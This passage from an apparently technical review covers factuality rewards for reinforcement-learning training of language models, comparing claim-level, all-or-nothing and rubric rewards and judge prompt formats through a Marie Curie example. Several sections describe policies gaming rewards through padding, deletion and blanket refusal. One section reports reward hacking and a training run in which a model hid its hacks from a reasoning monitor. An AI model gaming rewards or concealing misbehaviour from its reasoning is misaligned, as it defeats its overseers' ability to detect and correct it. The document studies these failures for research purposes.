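CURE uses separate checks to prevent this. A small Llama model scores whether the claims are relevant to the question, whether they can be verified, and whether the list matches the reasoning. If any score is 0.7 or lower, the whole output gets −1 instead of the sum. The last column shows that this makes padding the worst choice in the group. However, the one very low reward also pulls down the mean, which gives even the answer that says Paris a positive advantage. The protection again depends on how well the judge recognizes filler.

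The penalty ε sets the balance between accuracy and coverage. At ε = 0, wrong claims don't reduce the reward, so the policy can guess without limit. At ε = 1, a correct claim adds no reward, so the policy has no incentive to state even high-confidence facts. Liu and Wang tried values from 0 to 1 and measured accuracy on three benchmarks and recall on a fourth, which has a list of reference claims for each question. The best trade-off was at 0.6, and at 1.0 the model became too cautious and lost recall.

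CURE's claims were correct 84.4% of the time on FactBench, 90.2% on LongFact and 65.9% on biographies, compared with 77.1%, 79.4% and 47.1% for the model trained by Chen and colleagues. The comparison favors CURE because CURE drops claims with confidence below 0.8 and is evaluated on the policy's own list of claims, while the other model's answers went through VeriScore's extractor. The reward formula accounts for little of the gain, since CURE's model had already reached 82.5%, 89.8% and 64.7% before the stage that used it. Most of the improvement on biographies came from the previous stage, which taught the model to give realistic confidence scores.

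That previous stage did not use GRPO. Liu and Wang first tried GRPO with confidence in the same sum, adding a bonus for each claim whose confidence matched its correctness, but the model learned to give about 95% of its claims confidence scores above 0.9. GRPO compares whole outputs that make different claims, so differences in how many claims were right outweighed differences in how well the confidence scores matched their correctness. The same problem applies to any reward that adds up claims. Liu and Wang got better results by training on pairs of outputs with the same claims and different confidence scores.

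### Merging repeated claims and weighting the rest

*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model whose training combines a rubric score with a penalty for unsupported claims. The simplest penalty is the share of claims that are unsupported, and the paper names two ways to exploit it. In "redundancy-induced dilution", the model adds correct but low-value statements, which would reduce the Curie answer's penalty from 1/9 to 1/14. In "penalty-induced conservatism", the model writes short, cautious answers to avoid any penalty.

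Against dilution, the system groups claims with similar meanings and keeps one from each group, so repeating a fact in other words earns nothing. It then gives each remaining claim a weight and calculates

factuality reward = −(total weight of failed claims) / (total weight of all claims)

A claim fails if the checker labels it "refuted" or "uncertain". In the paper, the weights are meant to make an error in a core diagnosis carry a larger penalty than one in a side remark. But a claim's weight is its highest similarity to any sentence in the response, and doesn't depend on the question. A filler claim from a short, plain sentence is nearly identical to that sentence, so it gets a high weight. If the nine Curie claims each had a weight of 0.8 and the five filler claims 0.9, padding would cut the penalty from 0.111 to 0.068, compared with 0.071 without weights. The method should therefore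 work against repetition, but it doesn't protect against new facts that are off topic.

Against conservatism, the system makes the penalty depend on the rubric score:

reward = rubric score + g × factuality reward

The factor g is close to 0 when the rubric score is below 0.75 and close to 1 when it is above 0.95, with a smooth rise in between. The model can thus learn to give useful answers before errors reduce its reward much. But in the middle of that range, where g rises quickly, a higher rubric score can lower the total reward. For an answer in which 30% of the weight belongs to failed claims, improving the rubric score from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the total reward from 0.78 to 0.62, so a policy that can't yet fix its errors would do better to stay slightly unhelpful.

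*Baichuan-M3* also speeds up checking by storing each verdict and reusing it when the same claim, or one with a similar meaning, comes up again. This helps because answers to the same question share many claims. As the store grew, the share of claims it covered rose from under 40% to about 80%, which cut outside searches by roughly 85%. However, the paper acknowledges that two claims with slightly different drug doses may share a verdict even when the difference matters.

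### Sending each label back to its words

Each of these rewards gives the whole answer one number, so training can still make the word "Paris" more likely along with the rest of a good answer, as in the first section. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving different words different advantages. It applies this method to claims in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and checks them against supplied Wikipedia passages.

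For each claim, FARCA works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o extracts the claim and marks the words in the reasoning that stated it.
2. A checker scores the claim, and the system rescales the score to r, which runs from −1 for contradicted to 1 for supported.
3. The system removes the most relevant sentence from the evidence and scores the claim again. A large change suggests that the verdict depended on real evidence, so the claim gets a reliability weight w closer to 1.
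4. The words that stated the claim get a new advantage, which mixes the advantage A of the whole output with one that follows the claim's score:

new advantage = (1 − w) × A + w × r × |A|

Suppose the reasoning says that Curie died in Paris, and the output as a whole has an advantage of +0.45. The checker scores the claim −0.9, but only −0.1 when the sentence about Passy is removed. That change gives a weight of 0.96, and the words about Paris get an advantage of −0.37, so training discourages them while still encouraging the rest of the output. If removing the sentence had changed nothing, the weight would be 0.31 and their advantage would stay positive at +0.18, because the system would treat the verdict as a likely mistake by the checker.

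The average of the weighted scores is also part of the reward for the whole output, along with points for a correct final answer and a valid format. In training, about 11% of the passages that stated a claim ended up with an advantage of the opposite sign.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 3 billion parameters. Averaged over four factuality benchmarks, it scored 1.75 points higher with Qwen and 2.21 points higher with Llama than the best earlier method, which assigns credit to whole reasoning steps. When they spread each signal over the whole sentence instead of the words that made the claim, Qwen's average fell from 25.4 to 24.4. Treating every verdict as fully reliable lowered it by about as much. These parts of the method therefore seem to help by about a point each. The gains in mathematics were larger, with Qwen scoring 63.2% on the MATH-500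 benchmark compared with 53.2% for ordinary GRPO on the same data. Some of that improvement may have a cause other than factual credit, since the mathematics problems went through standard training.

### The objection to rewarding reasoning text

Developers read a model's reasoning partly to catch behavior that its final output would hide. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, showed that GPT-4o could read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, and catch it hacking its reward in coding tasks. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that this oversight may be fragile and ask developers to consider how their training decisions affect it. Training that rewards good-looking reasoning may change the reasoning without changing the model's behavior.

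*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case of this, a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. The run was small and not part of any released model, but it shows that a model's reasoning can look better while its behavior gets worse.

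FARCA penalizes false statements rather than a model's descriptions of its own misconduct, and reducing false statements in the reasoning is a reasonable aim. But its reward allows the same evasion. Reasoning with no checkable claims gets a factual score of 0, which is higher than the negative score for a false claim. A model could leave a guess that Curie died in Paris out of its reasoning and still put it in the answer. Xie and colleagues found that the share of the reasoning covered by checkable claims rose early in training and stayed higher, so the models did not simply stop stating facts. That measurement can't detect a guess that a model used but left out of its reasoning.

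Useful reasoning also includes ideas that turn out to be wrong. A model might write, "Perhaps she died in Paris, but the sanatorium was in Passy." If the extractor treats "she died in Paris" as a claim, training will discourage the model from raising a possibility it correctly rejected. The benchmarks score only final answers, so they can't show whether the reasoning still reflects how the model reached those answers.

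The objection also applies to CURE, which trains on claims in the reasoning and rewrites the model's statements of confidence. Chen and colleagues avoid most of the problem by checking only the claims in the final answer. The reasoning still gets the answer's advantage, but no judge checks it for factual errors, so making it look more accurate doesn't raise the reward. FARCA's method of tracing a claim to its words could also work on the final answer. It would then discourage "Paris" in the text the user reads but not in the reasoning, although Xie and colleagues did not test this.

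## Rewards that require an answer free of errors

When a reward is the share of claims that are true, or a sum of claim scores, true claims can make up for false ones, so a model can raise its reward by padding an answer with true claims. An all-or-nothing reward prevents this by giving an answer 1 if the judge finds no errors and 0 if it finds any, however much of the rest is true.

Researchers have tried two forms of this reward. In the first, a judge labels every claim or sentence, and the answer gets a reward of 1 only if the evidence supports them all. In the second, a judge compares the whole answer with the evidence in one step, and the answer gets 1 unless the judge finds a contradiction.

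When evidence is missing, the first form counts the gap as an error and the second ignores it. If the search misses the page that names Passy, the answer that says Paris gets a reward of 0 under the first form and 1 under the second.

Both forms make the score less sensitive to how finely an extractor splits the answer. Factual precision for the original Curie answer ranged from 0.67 to 0.92 depending on the split. The all-or-nothing reward is 0 whether the answer is split into three sentences, nine claims or twelve fact units, as long as the judge catches the error.

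### The four Curie answers again

The table compares the all-or-nothing reward with S/(T + 1), the first term of the Meta reward. Each advantage is again the reward minus the group mean.

| Answer | S / (T + 1) | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.800 | −0.060 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Last sentence removed | 0.875 | +0.015 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Five filler claims added | 0.867 | +0.006 | 0 | −0.5 |
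| Corrected | 0.900 | +0.040 | 1 | +0.5 |

Padding no longer raises the reward, because filler can't offset the error. But deleting the error earns as much as correcting it, and deletion is easier because the policy doesn't need to know about Passy. An answer with ten errors gets the same reward of 0 as an answer with one, so the policy gets no credit for fixing nine of the ten.

This kind of reward also favors short answers. If each claim has a 90% chance of being right and errors are independent, a nine-claim answer earns 0.39 on average and a one-claim answer earns 0.90. Adding a claim multiplies the expected reward by the chance that the claim is right, so even a near-certain fact can't raise it. An answer that says only "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" earns the full reward, so something other than the reward has to keep answers informative.

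### One check of the whole answer

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested the second form, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward. (This is a different team from Chen and colleagues at Meta.) They took real users' questions from a collection of chatbot conversations and, before training, stored up to ten web pages for each question. During training, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant chunks of those pages. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then reads the question, the answer and the chunks, writes a short reason and returns 0 or 1. The model is prompted not to count omissions as errors.

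Skipping claim extraction made this check two to four times as fast as VeriScore. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B with this reward, with a VeriScore reward, and with a judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. AlpacaEval, in the fourth column, uses a judge to compare answers to everyday requests and adjusts for their length. The last column shows the average score on ten benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and coding.

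| Training reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The binary reward was only 3.1 points better than VeriScore on long answers, but the model kept almost all of its AlpacaEval score, while training with VeriScore lowered that score by 12.5 points. The gap on long answers was larger for the smaller Qwen3-4B, which went from 66.2% to 37.7% with the binary reward and to 46.9% with VeriScore.

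The policy removed mostly wrong claims. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The evaluation counted a claim as wrong if the retrieved text did not support it, a stricter standard than the reward used. So there is no sign that the policy filled its biographies with inventions that no page mentions, although 5 of the 13.6 claims still lacked support.

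The comparison with VeriScore is less direct than it looks in the table. The VeriScore reward, as Chen and colleagues describe it, had no relevance term. This may explain some of the AlpacaEval gap, since adding relevance also raised the win rate of Meta's model. The researchers also stopped VeriScore training at 1,000 steps to limit the damage to other abilities, while binary training typically ran for 2,000.

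In a comparison in *Only Say What You Know*, a separate group trained four models with each reward and scored them by F1@K. The binary reward scored higher on two models and lower on the other two, never by more than 0.7 points. Qwen3-8B hardly changed from its initial 65.6, scoring 65.8 with the binary reward and 65.2 with VeriScore. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.5 to about 68 with both. F1@K doesn't measure relevance, so these results don't show whether the binary reward produces less filler.

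### The penalty that keeps answers from shrinking

The binary reward works only alongside the penalty for drifting from the original model. When Chen and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 0.001 in one test, the policy learned to write short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this. The main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without the same problem, so the safe value seems to depend on the model.

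Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, explains why the penalty matters so much. The reward by itself is indifferent between all policies that never make an error, including one that gives the same safe answer every time. With a penalty of weight β on the drift, measured by a quantity called KL divergence, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

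original probability × exp(reward / β)

All error-free answers have the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and keeps their relative probabilities unchanged. As β shrinks towards zero, the trained model approaches the original model with every answer that contains errors filtered out. The 2026 conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* adds a similar result, that the method makes answers with errors less likely and preserves the distribution of error-free ones.

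Suppose the original model can write only the four Curie answers, with these probabilities:

| Answer | Original model | β = 0.25 | β close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, says Paris | 60% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Last sentence removed | 20% | 63.9% | 66.7% |
| Five filler claims added | 10% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Corrected | 10% | 32.0% | 33.3% |

The shortened answer stays twice as likely as the corrected one because it was twice as likely before training. A model that rarely wrote "Passy" will mostly learn to leave out where Curie died. This is reasonable if the model doesn't know, but it makes the model more cautious without making it more knowledgeable.

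Real training doesn't reach this ideal because a neural network usually can't represent the filtered distribution exactly. It can only approximate it, and a small β favors the approximation with the fewest errors, even if it is far from the original model. In Dymetman's toy example with five possible outputs, a small enough β favors a policy that is valid 98% of the time but puts most of its probability on a single output over one that is valid 93% of the time and close to the filtered model. For factual answers, short outputs are the easiest to keep valid, which is consistent with the collapse at the weaker penalty.

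### Learning to say "I don't know"

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets a binary reward of 1. A short answer with a 70% chance of being right gets only 0.7 on average. A policy trained on this reward alone would therefore learn to refuse every question it isn't certain about, and again only the drift penalty prevents this.

Qwen3-8B learned to refuse selectively. When prompted to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the trained model did so on 55.2% of PopQA questions and on 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the PopQA questions it attempted, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required a guess, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so the model had not lost the knowledge.

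In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a correct answer to a short question a reward of 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the chance of being right is above 10%. Their models first learned to refuse and became more accurate only later in training.

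This caution did not carry over to prompts without the instruction. The researchers trained a model on questions, half of which came with an instruction to say "I don't know" when appropriate. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model identified none of the unanswerable questions. A developer who wants a product to abstain should probably include the instruction in the system prompt as well as train for abstention.

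### Requiring support for every claim

For long answers, Wang and colleagues used the first form of the reward. A judge splits the answer into parts, labels each part, and gives a reward of 1 only if the context supports all the factual parts. The published prompt tells the judge to split the answer by sentence and give an excerpt for each sentence it labels as supported or contradicted. Bad formatting and thin content each carry a penalty of at most 0.2. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B before and after training. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct.

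| Benchmark | Answers with no wrong claims | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (with a source document) | 47.1% → 79.4% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| FActScore biographies | 5.0% → 44.2% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact | 38.0% → 73.0% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |

On two of the three benchmarks, the model dropped many correct claims along with the wrong ones. The gain on biographies is also smaller than it looks, because the trained models refused about 30% of those questions and the evaluation counts an answer with no claims as correct. Refusals could make up about two-thirds of the 44.2%.

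Removing the drift penalty helps explain the shrinkage, because it left nothing tying the policy to the original model's level of detail. The penalty for thin content was also too small to replace it. In the earlier example with 90% accuracy per claim, a one-claim answer with the full 0.2 penalty would still earn 0.70 on average, far more than the 0.39 for nine claims.

They tried two other remedies. One rewarded an answer if a judge found it more informative than the original model's answer, but the judge kept preferring the short, accurate answers, and the number of claims hardly rose. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the original model's answer. Answers grew longer, and their accuracy on all three benchmarks was the lowest of the methods compared.

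### Paying for what an answer should contain

The same researchers, joined by four others, returned to the problem within a year. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, reward the answer for covering a list of points specific to the question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a rubric, and a third model merges the two into at most 25 required and optional points. Coverage, C, is

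- 0.8 × the share of required points covered, if any are missing
- 0.8 + 0.2 × the share of optional points covered, once all the required ones are there

With no optional points, full coverage scores 0.8. The simplest combined reward is

reward = 0.5 × G + 0.5 × C

where G is the all-or-nothing score. Suppose the Curie rubric requires the two elements, the two prizes and the fact that she was the first to win two, and makes the dates and places of birth and death optional. The corrected answer earns 1.00 and the shortened one 0.95, so correcting is better than deleting again. The original and padded answers both earn 0.475, because filler covers no points. However, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" earns 0.50, slightly more than the nine-claim answer with one wrong city. The all-or-nothing term still outweighs a great deal of useful content.

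Another version, 0.5 × G + 0.4 × C + 0.1 × R, adds relevance: R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. The study compared these rewards with one adapted from Meta's, which combines G with terms for detail and relevance. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

| Training reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Claims per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
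| None | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Support and rubric | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 | 18.0% |
| Support, rubric and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 37.6% |

Rewarding support alone almost doubled the share of fully supported answers but halved the win rate in creative writing, which was not part of the training. Rewarding the rubric alone lowered the share of fully supported answers and raised the win rate. Only the reward with all three terms beat the original model in every column of the table, though it lost most of the gain in support that came from rewarding support alone.

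The fall in coverage from 0.459 to 0.334 is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 70% of it comes from biographies written without a source. Coverage there dropped below 0.05 for every trained version, including the one rewarded only for coverage. On the other three benchmarks, the support-only reward raised coverage slightly on two and lowered it from 0.60 to 0.43 on FACTS Grounding.

Results are more consistent for a second model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose coverage falls on all four benchmarks. Some of this model's figures differ between the paper's summary and detailed tables, but in both, the support-only reward more than doubles the share of fully supported answers and cuts average coverage from 0.36 to between 0.16 and 0.22. In early runs, the model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, and Wang and colleagues had to add a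 fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

### Checking only the weakest claim

An all-or-nothing reward needs only one error to reach its verdict, so checking the other claims is wasted effort once the judge has found it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, build a training method on this. If R(c) is 1 when claim c is correct and 0 when it is wrong, then

all-or-nothing reward = the minimum of R(c) over all claims c

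A second language model, the critic, reads the answer and names the one fact most likely to be wrong. A validator checks that fact against Wikipedia. If the fact is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If it is right, the rewards are reversed. For the original Curie answer, a good critic would name the claim that she died in Paris. A critic that picked one of the nine claims at random would find the error only 11% of the time, so the method depends on training the critic along with the policy. Wu and colleagues train both with DPO, which compares outputs that passed with outputs that failed, though GRPO would also work.

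They trained models to write biographies of four or eight sentences, using 120 people for training and 50 for testing. For eight sentences with Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Factual precision | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Checking every fact (FactTune-FS) | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 439,000 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 77,000 |

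RLAC reached slightly higher precision with less than a fifth of the checks. The fixed number of sentences also limits how much a policy can shorten its answers, a protection that ordinary questions don't provide.

The critic has to keep learning. With Qwen3-4B, a frozen critic led to a precision of 0.825, slightly better than the 0.817 with a trained one, but the policy achieved this by writing fewer facts. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 21.6 with the trained critic and 19.6 before training. The policy learned to avoid what the frozen critic tended to flag, until only about a fifth of the facts it flagged were wrong. The checking also has to be reliable. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, precision fell below that of the untrained model.

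### Whether the reward needs decomposition

Chen and colleagues argue that the binary reward works because it evaluates the answer as a whole and gives no partial credit. They tested three alternatives, and all did worse on the balance between accuracy and usefulness. The first gave a reward of 1 to any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5. The second rewarded the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, and the policy learned to add correct but less relevant statements. The third had the same whole-answer judge give a rating from 0 to 10, and the policy learned the styles that the judge rated higher.

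These tests support the all-or-nothing rule better than they support judging an answer without splitting it into claims. A threshold of 0.5 passes an answer in which almost half the claims lack support, so it is a much looser rule than the binary reward. The tests did not include a judge that lists the claims and gives 1 only if the evidence contradicts none of them, which would differ from the binary reward only in splitting the answer into claims.

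The binary judge is instructed to "examine each factual claim" and compare it with the search results, but it doesn't write the claims down. For a long answer, this saves time but leaves no record of whether the judge examined every claim, and judges that read whole reports in one pass often miss a planted error.

The advantage of the all-or-nothing rule is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues compared training with their reward to training with the share of supported claims as the reward. Using the share made single claims slightly more accurate and made little difference to the number of flawless answers. Their training had no drift penalty, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other, but the result makes it unlikely that a strict rule is always better.

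The strongest argument against decomposition is that a single check per answer takes less computation than extracting and verifying dozens of claims. With RLAC, the difference grows with the length of the answer. Neither method did worse than full checking on its own factuality tests. A yes-or-no reward doesn't seem to require a complete list of claims.

To measure the result, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to extract claims from the trained model's biographies. The count is the evidence that the policy dropped wrong facts and kept right ones. Without it, an answer cut from 30 claims to 13.6 would look like the same collapse that the weak penalty caused. RLAC's frozen critic would have looked like an improvement if judged by precision alone. A developer who trains with a whole-answer check should therefore still count supported and unsupported claims in a sample of answers throughout the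 run, and stop it or strengthen the drift penalty if the number of supported claims starts to fall.

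## How the format of judgments changes the training signal

An all-or-nothing reward has only two values, so answers in the same rollout group often tie, and GRPO then gives them the same advantage even if one is better. A judge that rates each point from 0 to 10 can reduce these ties by separating answers that a true-or-false judge scores the same. Verdict format also matters because if a program can't read a verdict, the number substituted for it changes the advantage of every answer in the group.

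### Ties and uniform groups

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* measures ties in two ways. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs within a group that have identical rewards, averaged over all groups. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every answer has the same reward. In the paper's example, a group of eight answers has six scores of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, so it is not uniform. The six equal scores form 15 of the group's 28 pairs, which gives a tie rate of 53.6%.

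That group still provides a training signal. GRPO gives each of the six tied answers an advantage of +0.47 and the other two −0.28 and −2.56. Training moves the policy away from the two weaker answers but can't distinguish the best of the six. A group whose answers all get the same score provides no signal, so the computation used to generate and judge them is wasted.

With a yes-or-no reward, uniform groups are common when questions are very easy or very hard. If the policy earns the reward with probability p, all G answers in a group get the same reward with probability

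p^G + (1 − p)^G

A group of 16 answers all get the same mark 44% of the time at p = 0.95 and almost never at p = 0.5. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) had this problem while training a model for Indian languages, described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. A judge scored answers to 70% of their prompts, and a program marked answers to the other 30% right or wrong. Between 35% and 49% of the program-marked groups were uniform and dropped out of training, so the actual ratio of judge-scored to program-marked prompts was closer to 80:20.

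One remedy is to sample extra questions. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, draws 12 times as many questions as it needs and keeps only groups whose rewards differ. This is practical when a program checks the answers, but a claim-level judge would have to run a full round of judging on each group before it could be discarded.

Another option is to make the judge rank the answers. *AgentTune* (2026), a training toolkit, has a mode that scores all the answers in one prompt and enforces a strict ranking. Raj and colleagues' judge compares each of 16 answers with its neighbours in a ring and must always prefer one. This rules out uniform groups and takes 16 calls, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. But a forced ranking separates answers even when they are equally accurate. If four Curie answers were all correct, the judge would have to rank them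 by something else, such as style. The policy that Raj and colleagues trained with this judge began wrapping short answers in full sentences and lost 24 to 38 F1 points on tests that expect a bare phrase. Their experiment doesn't show whether the forced ranking or the judge's general preferences caused this.

*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that if a judge gives every answer in a group the same score, the other reward terms alone determine the ranking. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, if one answer in four then received a bonus of just 0.01 for neat formatting, its advantage would be +1.73.

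*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) links a training collapse to this division. When the researchers added a reward for an agent's own predictions, training collapsed with two algorithms that divide by the group's standard deviation but not with three that don't, though some of these results come from a single run. The paper advises leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does. In one experiment, Raj and colleagues used a milder fix, setting a minimum of 0.05 for the divisor. For the group in the first section with rewards of 0.85, 0.84, 0.83 and 0.82, that would cut the best answer's advantage from 1.34 to 0.30.

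### Three changes to a judge's prompt

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tested three changes to a judge's prompt by training models with each version. The judge assessed answers to medical and scientific questions against each question's rubric items. The reward was the total weight of the items an answer met, divided by the total positive weight. With the standard prompt, the judge saw one item per call, wrote a short critique and then returned true or false.

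The policies were Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, and the training judges were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. GRPO sampled eight answers per question. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained policies on two test sets in each field. Two policies, two judges and four test sets gave 16 comparisons between each change and the standard prompt. The last two columns below show the average differences in test score on a scale of 0 to 100.

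| Change to the standard prompt | Higher test score | Average change, Qwen judge | Average change, GPT-OSS judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 10 of 16 | +0.35 | +1.10 |
| Verdict before critique | 12 of 16 | +1.84 | +0.05 |
| All items in one call | 6 of 16 | −1.18 | −0.40 |

These margins are small. Scores typically varied by about 0.5 to 1.5 points between repeated runs of the same set-up, and in one case by 7.1 points. Counting wins also gives a lead of 0.1 points the same weight as a lead of 3. In a separate test without training, having a judge pick the best of 40 answers raised scores by 17.2 points on average, although that judge could see the grading rubric.

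No people checked the results. GPT-OSS-120B graded the policies and was one of three models whose votes served as the correct labels for measuring the judges' accuracy. It belongs to the same family as one of the training judges, so it may share that judge's preferences.

### Ratings or true and false

Suppose a rubric item asks for the place and year of Curie's death. One answer gives only the year and another gives neither. A true-or-false judge fails both, while a judge that rates answers in whole numbers from 0 to 10 might give them 5 and 0. A rubric of seven equally weighted items allows 8 possible rewards with true-or-false verdicts and 71 with ratings.

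Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and field, and lowered the uniformity rate in seven. The researchers suggest that ratings led to better policies because of this finer detail. The benefit depended on the judge, since ratings won seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B but only three of eight with the smaller Qwen judge.

The ratings were not consistently more accurate than true-or-false verdicts. With GPT-OSS-20B, they were less accurate in all four settings, yet they trained better policies. This can happen because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, so a judge that scores every answer 0.1 too high is less accurate but produces the same advantages. Training depends on whether the judge ranks the answers to each question correctly, which the study did not measure directly.

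The accuracy figures are also hard to compare across formats, because a rating that is one point off counts as 90% correct, while a wrong true-or-false verdict counts as 0. This scoring also helps explain why ratings looked more stable when the judge repeated its work, since a change from 6 to 7 counts as only a small difference.

A rating is less natural for claims. "Marie Curie died in Paris" is false, and a score of 4 would give little information about it. Splitting an item into smaller ones, such as the place and the year, would also give partial credit while keeping the labels simple, but the study did not test this.

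### Verdict first or critique first

The training results are evidence against the earlier advice to put the analysis before the label. Judges that gave the verdict before the critique led to the best score, or a tie for the best, in 12 of 16 settings. Judges that gave the critique first did so in 3 settings, as did judges that gave no critique.

Nearly all of the gain came from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. With GPT-OSS-20B, the average difference was 0.05 points. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it, and that giving the verdict first avoids this. GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it replies, which may be why the order hardly mattered for that model.

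The verdict-first format had the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. It made the judges more lenient, so they correctly passed more of the items an answer met but also wrongly passed more of the items it missed. Critiques agreed with verdicts more often when the verdict came first, but this is weak evidence of better judging, because a judge can write the critique to justify a verdict it has already given.

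Ties can't explain the result. With the Qwen judge, the verdict-first format produced more ties than the critique-first format in all four settings, yet the policies trained with it scored higher in all eight comparisons. Two other results for Qwen3-1.7B also show that ties and scores are only loosely connected. The tie and uniformity rates come from one run of each set-up.

| Field and judge | Format | Tie rate | Uniform groups | Scores on the two test sets |
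|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-20B | Critique first | 34.8% | 6.2% | 26.1 and 32.1 |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-20B | No critique | 69.4% | 38.8% | 26.2 and 32.3 |
| Science, Qwen2.5-3B | One item per call | 26.3% | 2.6% | 55.8 and 51.6 |
| Science, Qwen2.5-3B | All items in one call | 63.6% | 33.8% | 54.7 and 49.4 |

In medicine, the tie rate doubled and more than a third of the groups gave no training signal, but the policy did no worse. In science, the tie rate rose by a similar amount and the policy lost one to two points, but the judge had also become less accurate. A high tie rate is a reason to inspect a judge, but it doesn't predict how well the policy will perform.

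The researchers repeated the tests with a 7-billion-parameter policy and judge. The verdict-first format scored higher on three of four test sets but lost 3.5 points on the fourth, so its average was slightly lower. The evidence for putting the verdict first therefore comes mostly from one small judge, whose critiques were free-form explanations of whether an answer met a rubric item. Comparing a claim with quotations from several passages takes more steps, so writing the analysis first may help more with that task. A developer with a small judge should try both orders.

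### One item per call or all at once

Judging every item in one call takes less compute than judging each item separately, but it raised the uniformity rate in all eight settings and lowered accuracy in seven. The Qwen judge became more lenient, especially with items in the early and middle parts of the list. GPT-OSS-20B's judgments changed much less, and the policies trained on them lost only 0.4 points on average. In the test with 7-billion-parameter models, each approach scored higher on two test sets.

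The single-call prompt in the earlier section has the same weakness, because it asks for labels on all nine Curie claims at once. Making fewer calls is probably worth this weakness if the judge is strong. With a weak judge, a developer could shuffle the claims and check whether the labels depend on their position.

### When the policy breaks the format

Many training set-ups require the policy to format its output in a certain way, for example with its reasoning inside tags. *RLAR* (2026) sets the reward to 0 if the tags are wrong, and other systems subtract points. These penalties also affect the well-formed answers, because they lower the group's mean reward.

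Three of the Curie answers scored 0.80, 0.875 and 0.90 with the reward S/(T + 1). The table shows their advantages in a group of three and in a group with a fourth answer that gets −1 for bad formatting.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage in a group of three | Advantage with the malformed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says Paris | 0.80 | −1.37 | +0.50 |
| Last sentence removed | 0.875 | +0.39 | +0.60 |
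| Corrected | 0.90 | +0.98 | +0.63 |
| Malformed | −1 | – | −1.73 |

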